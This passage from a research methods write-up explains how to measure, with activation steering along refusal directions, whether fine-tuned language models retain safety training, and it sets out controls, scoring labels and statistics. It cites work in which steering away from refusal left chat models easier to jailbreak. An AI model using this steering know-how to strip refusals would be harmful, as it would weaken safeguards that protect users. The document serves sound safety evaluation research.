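Here |h| is the length of the activation, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and c is the *relative strength*. If activations have length 100 in the eroded model and 160 in the control, adding a vector of length 20 gives c = 0.2 in the first and 0.125 in the second. Models from the same family may differ less than this, but the difference is easy to check. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports both raw and relative strength, so readers can make either comparison.

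The range and step size of c should be chosen carefully. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports average activation lengths of 244 to 391 in a vision-language model, but the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of only 33 to 59. A push with c = 1 would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper predicted that it would produce degenerate text. If refusal directions have similar proportions, the values of c worth testing are near 0.15, and steps of 0.1 are too coarse to find them.

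Researchers can also match the effect of steering across models instead of the steering strength. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts the strength of each steering method until it reaches the same average score for the target concept. A refusal study could raise the strength in each model until the model refuses half of the harmful tuning prompts, then compare how many harmless requests each model refuses. The refusal rate on harmful prompts would no longer be evidence, because the researchers would have set it.

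### Lost steerability or a rotated direction

To tell lost steerability from a rotated refusal direction, *Anatomy of Post-Training* steered each model with two refusal vectors. The study started from four models that had completed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and gave them preference training in a standard form and in several variants. It used 800 prompts to compute a refusal vector for every checkpoint and kept 200 for testing. It then added the SFT checkpoint's vector to each later model at a range of strengths, and repeated the sweep with each model's own vector.

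For most training methods the two sets of curves were fairly similar, even though standard preference training had raised the share of harmful responses from 15.7% to 21.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.4% to 19.7% in Tulu 3 70B. The exception was a variant that shifted activations along the refusal direction during training. Models trained this way responded weakly to the SFT vector and also weakly, though less so, to their own. This suggests both that the direction had rotated and that the models had become harder to steer. The researchers saw this weakening when they steered towards compliance, so it is little evidence of how well those models would recover refusal.

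The researchers read the similar curves as evidence that training preserved the models' representation of refusal, but they did not include a base model. Adding the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B to the same sweep would help show how much of the response predates safety training.

A recovery study can run both sweeps on the eroded model and the control, and read the results for each model as follows.

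| Aligned model's vector | Model's own vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model responds to the aligned direction, and may share much of it |
| Fails | Works | The model refuses along a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | The model does not respond to this kind of steering, or the settings are wrong |
| Works | Fails | The model's own vector is a poor estimate, or reflects topic more than refusal |

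If the eroded model and the control fall in the same row, their vectors give no reason to credit safety training. These researchers scaled every vector to length one, which can hide a weakened signal, so they also recorded each vector's original length.

### Curves over strength and layer

Comparing the two models at a single steering strength can make them look very different or nearly identical, depending on the strength chosen. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of expressing a concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength rises, and the refusal curves in *Anatomy of Post-Training* have a similar shape. Two such curves can be far apart at moderate strengths and meet at high ones.

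| Relative strength | Eroded: harmful / harmless refused | Eroded: selective gain | Control: harmful / harmless refused | Control: selective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 2% | – | 20% / 2% | – |
| 0.05 | 35% / 3% | 14 | 25% / 3% | 4 |
| 0.10 | 80% / 8% | 54 | 45% / 15% | 12 |
| 0.15 | 97% / 40% | 39 | 80% / 38% | 24 |
| 0.20 | 100% / 95% | −13 | 99% / 96% | −15 |

The difference in selective gain between the two models is 2 points at a strength of 0.20 and 42 points at 0.10, the strength a study would use if it tuned only on the eroded model. Comparing each model at its own best strength gives 54 − 24 = 30 points. This is the fairest single figure, but readers should see the whole curves.

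Layers need the same treatment. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), the best refusal vector came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. The best token positions after the instruction also differed. They were the last, the fourth from last and the eighth from last. In a chat model, those positions hold parts of the chat template. A base model with a plainer format has other tokens there, or none, so the last token before the answer is a safer choice.

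The usual rule for choosing a layer also puts base models at a disadvantage. Arditi and colleagues preferred vectors whose removal stops refusal, but a model that rarely refuses has little refusal to remove. Choosing by selective gain on the tuning prompts works for every model. Joad and colleagues instead took the smallest strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful validation prompts while keeping harmless refusals under a limit. If no strength meets both conditions in the control, the study should record a failure to recover refusal and not relax the limit.

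The final test needs fresh prompts because trying many settings inflates the best score. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers and 5 strengths, and all 160 settings have a true refusal rate of 50%. With 100 tuning prompts and independent errors, the best setting would still score about 63% by luck. A control with the same true rate but only one setting would score about 50%, and the 13-point gap would come only from the difference in the number of settings tried.

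### Random and unrelated vectors

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the comparison should include random vectors of the same length as each refusal vector. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) scales refusal vectors and random ones to the same reference length for this reason. A refusal vector no better than a random one would outperform all of 19 random vectors one time in 20, so running about 20 is sensible.

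Using fewer random vectors can mislead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three random directions, which had no effect as long as the push was smaller than the activation. With a much larger push, one of the three partly broke down the model's refusals, producing wrong answers on 16 of 30 items. The main experiments therefore kept the push smaller than the activation. A recovery study should do the same, and should run the random vectors in both models, because fine-tuning may have made one model more fragile.

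Random vectors are a weak control, however, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions most of them point in directions along which the model's activations seldom vary. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts, compute the difference in means again, and scale it to the length of the refusal vector. The resulting vector reflects how activations vary but should contain little information about harm. The study of confabulation and refusal also included a shuffled-label direction, which had no effect at the smaller size.

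The opposite problem is a control that barely responds to any steering. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models towards honesty, reports that its effect on OLMo-3-7B fell from a score of 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 in the final chat model. In the reasoning version, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. Models at different stages of training can evidently differ in steerability for reasons unrelated to refusal. Steering every model towards something harmless, such as cheerful language, would show whether the control is hard to steer in general.

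### A prompt that both models can read

Giving both models identical text may not be fair, because a chat template contains special markers that a base model may never have learned to interpret, as the trouble with Gemma 2 9B's template showed.

Changing the text creates the opposite risk, since new wording can itself prompt refusals, as the description of a polite assistant did in Pythia 12B. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing formats on harmless tasks alone:

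1. Write several neutral formats, such as "User" and "Assistant", "Question" and "Answer", or "Request" and "Response". Leave out any mention of safety, politeness or rules.
2. Give each model simple harmless requests in every format, and keep the formats in which it usually answers them properly.
3. Fix those formats before looking at a single harmful request.
4. Run the harmful, harmless and borderline requests in all the formats that remain, and report the spread of results.

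The eroded model should also answer prompts in at least one of the control's formats, so that at least one comparison gives both models identical text. If it refuses less often without its usual template, part of its apparent retained safety depended on that template.

If a base model fails in every format, a few sample exchanges may help. In the experiments with Llama-2-7B, plain sample answers hardly changed its safety score, so they are fairly neutral. Several compliant answers in a row might still encourage compliance, but sample refusals would compromise the control more, because they would introduce the behaviour being tested.

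A safety prompt should have the same wording for both models, but it goes in the system prompt for a chat model and above the first label for a base model. Researchers should cut off each answer where the model starts writing the user's next turn, because otherwise a judge may score a conversation that the base model has invented.

### What counts as a refusal

Opening phrases are a poor measure of steered refusal because steering can act directly on the opening words without changing how the model treats harm. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for each possible token. The study of confabulation and refusal found that two nearly unrelated steering vectors both made a model begin with a refusal, because each pushed the activation far enough towards the stored vectors of typical refusal openings.

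A refusal rate based on whole answers can also mislead. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, to a model they call "Base" and to four versions fine-tuned for safety in Hausa. "Base" had a refusal rate of 100%, but the judge, another language model, rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality and only 0.4% as high. They conclude that "Base" looked safe because it could hardly write Hausa.

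"Base" here is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model with no extra Hausa training. The result shows what can go wrong when a model is weak at the task, as many base models are in chat. Because this model is aligned, the result cannot show that base models refuse, or that a never-aligned model would score 100%.

The 100% is the share of answers that the judge labelled SAFE rather than UNSAFE, and harmless information counted as SAFE, so it is not really a refusal rate either. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model described the shop, and when asked about controlling another person without consent, it repeated words from the prompt. The published examples mark both answers as containing no refusal. All four fine-tuned versions also scored 100%, although the share of low-quality answers ranged from about 55% to 95%, so the score did not distinguish between any of the five models.

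Four labels would have separated these cases. The examples below are invented replies to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety refusal | "I won't help you break into someone's home." |
| Incompetent refusal | "Sorry, I don't know how to do that." |
| Incoherence | Three more questions about locks, or a description of the neighbour's street |
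| Compliance | Instructions for opening the door |

Judges need a rule for answers that mix refusal with help. One of the fine-tuned Hausa models declined to help with the theft and then suggested workarounds. Judges should count an answer like that as compliance, and should separately record whether an answer contains harmful help.

Scoring should label incompetent refusals separately, even for a capable model. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including one from requests with missing information. Steering Gemma-2-9B-IT along the missing-information direction made it refuse 98% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones, typically with terse expressions of confusion. Their classifier correctly counted these as refusals, but hardly any reader would call them recovered safety.

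A classifier built for chat models may also miss the blunt refusals that some base models write. Suppose the eroded model and the control both refuse 80% of requests, but the classifier misses 5% of the eroded model's refusals and 25% of the control's. The measured rates would then be 76% and 60%, a 16-point gap caused entirely by classifier error. Two people should label a random sample of answers from each model so that researchers can estimate the classifier's error rate for each.

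#### Harmless requests, borderline requests and coherence

The test needs harmless requests to compute the selective gain, and borderline ones because they are harder to classify as harmful or harmless. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A model that refuses this request along with the dangerous ones may be reacting to the word "knife". Researchers should compute the selective gain once from safety refusals alone and once from all refusals, using the same harmful and harmless labels both times.

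Jailbreaks are also worth adding to the comparison. Goyal and Daumé steered chat models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused plainly harmful ones but became much easier to jailbreak, which the ordinary tests had not revealed. None of the 12 earlier steering studies in their overview had checked for this. Goyal and Daumé steered away from refusal, so their result may not carry over to steering that restores it. Still, a restored refusal that fails under the first jailbreak is a weaker sign of surviving safety training than one that holds.

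Steering that destroys a model's language can be mistaken for safety, so the study also needs a *coherence floor*, below which a steering setting is disqualified. A reasonable floor would require a steered model to answer harmless requests coherently at least 90% as often as it did unsteered. A second check is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* measures it on 200 Wikipedia passages and divides by the unsteered model's value. Perplexity alone would miss some failures, such as the irrelevant text that Falcon3-7B-Base produced even before steering.

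Excluding incoherent answers can change the result. Suppose the eroded model gives 60 refusals, 30 compliant answers and 10 incoherent ones, and the control gives 40, 20 and 40. The refusal rates are 60% and 40% of all answers, but 67% of coherent answers in both models. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the control giving more incoherent answers. Researchers should publish all the counts and, if their conclusion depends on which rate they use, explain why.

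### Sampling error, paired prompts and ceilings

Suppose the eroded model refuses 88 of 100 harmful prompts under steering and the control refuses 80 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.052,

and about twice that gives the usual 95% margin. The difference is therefore 8 points, give or take about 10, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 18. To detect a true difference of 8 points four times out of five, the researcher would need about 325 prompts per model.

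Excess recovery, the difference between two selective gains, is even less certain because it combines eight measured rates. In the earlier invented example, the eroded model exceeded the original control by 39 points and the altered control by 12. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per measurement, and errors treated as independent, the margins of error are about 20 and 18 points. The first margin excludes zero, but the second difference could easily be zero. Reducing the second margin to 6 points would take more than 900 prompts of each kind per measurement.

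Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because some requests are easy to refuse and others hard for any model. Only the prompts on which the models disagree then contribute to the difference. If the eroded model alone refuses 10 prompts and the control alone refuses 2, the difference is again 8 points, but the margin falls to

1.96 × √(10 + 2 − 8² / 100) / 100 = 0.066,

or 6.6 points, just small enough to exclude zero. If the disagreements are 18 and 10 instead, the difference is still 8 points and the margin is back to about 10. Studies should therefore publish the number of disagreements as well as the two rates.

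For selective gain and excess recovery, a *bootstrap* is a simpler way to estimate uncertainty than a formula. The researcher draws prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the score. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the score varies. Each draw must keep all the answers to a prompt together, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Lemofouet and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for small differences in future work on their test set. These intervals measure only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. If the researcher trained their own matched twin, repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the models themselves vary.

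More prompts do not remove a ceiling. A control that goes from 90% to 100% refusal gains 10 points, while an eroded model that goes from 20% to 100% gains 80, although the intervention eliminated all remaining compliance in both. The share of remaining compliance that it eliminated is

(H₁ − H₀) / (1 − H₀),

where H₀ and H₁ are the refusal rates on harmful requests before and after. This gives 100% for each model. It becomes unreliable when very little compliance remains, as with the Qwen checkpoint that refused all but five of 200 requests.

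Harder prompts are a better remedy. Joad and colleagues built a test set in which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, so steering could raise or lower either rate by the same amount. Researchers comparing two models could select harmful prompts that both answer without steering. If the models sample their answers randomly, some answers will change by chance, so researchers should select the prompts in one run and measure the starting refusal rates in another. The results would then apply only to those prompts, which may be harder to refuse than most.

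### Threats to the comparison

In this table, "overstates" means that the error makes the eroded model appear to have kept more safety training than it did.

| Threat | Effect on the estimate of retained safety | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning layer and strength on the eroded model only | Overstates | Search the same settings in each model, using separate prompts |
| Using only the aligned model's vector | Usually overstates, since the eroded model is closer to the source | Repeat with each model's own vector |
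| Using the same raw strength for activations of different sizes | Overstates if the control's activations are larger, understates if they are smaller | Match and report relative strength |
| Steering so hard that both models refuse everything | Understates, by hiding any difference | Plot curves that include harmless requests |
| A control that is hard to steer in any direction | Overstates | Steer it along an unrelated direction |
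| A chat template the control can't read | Overstates | Choose formats on harmless tasks |
| A format that hints at refusal | Usually understates, by making the control refuse more | Use several neutral labels without a description |
| Counting incoherent or incompetent answers as refusals | Usually understates, since the control gives more of them | Use four labels and a coherence floor |
| A judge that misses blunt refusals | Overstates if the control writes more of them | Check a sample from each model by hand |
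| A control that already refuses nearly everything | Overstates, because its refusal rate can't rise much | Use harder prompts and report the starting rates |
| Too few prompts | Either direction | Use paired prompts and report a margin of error |
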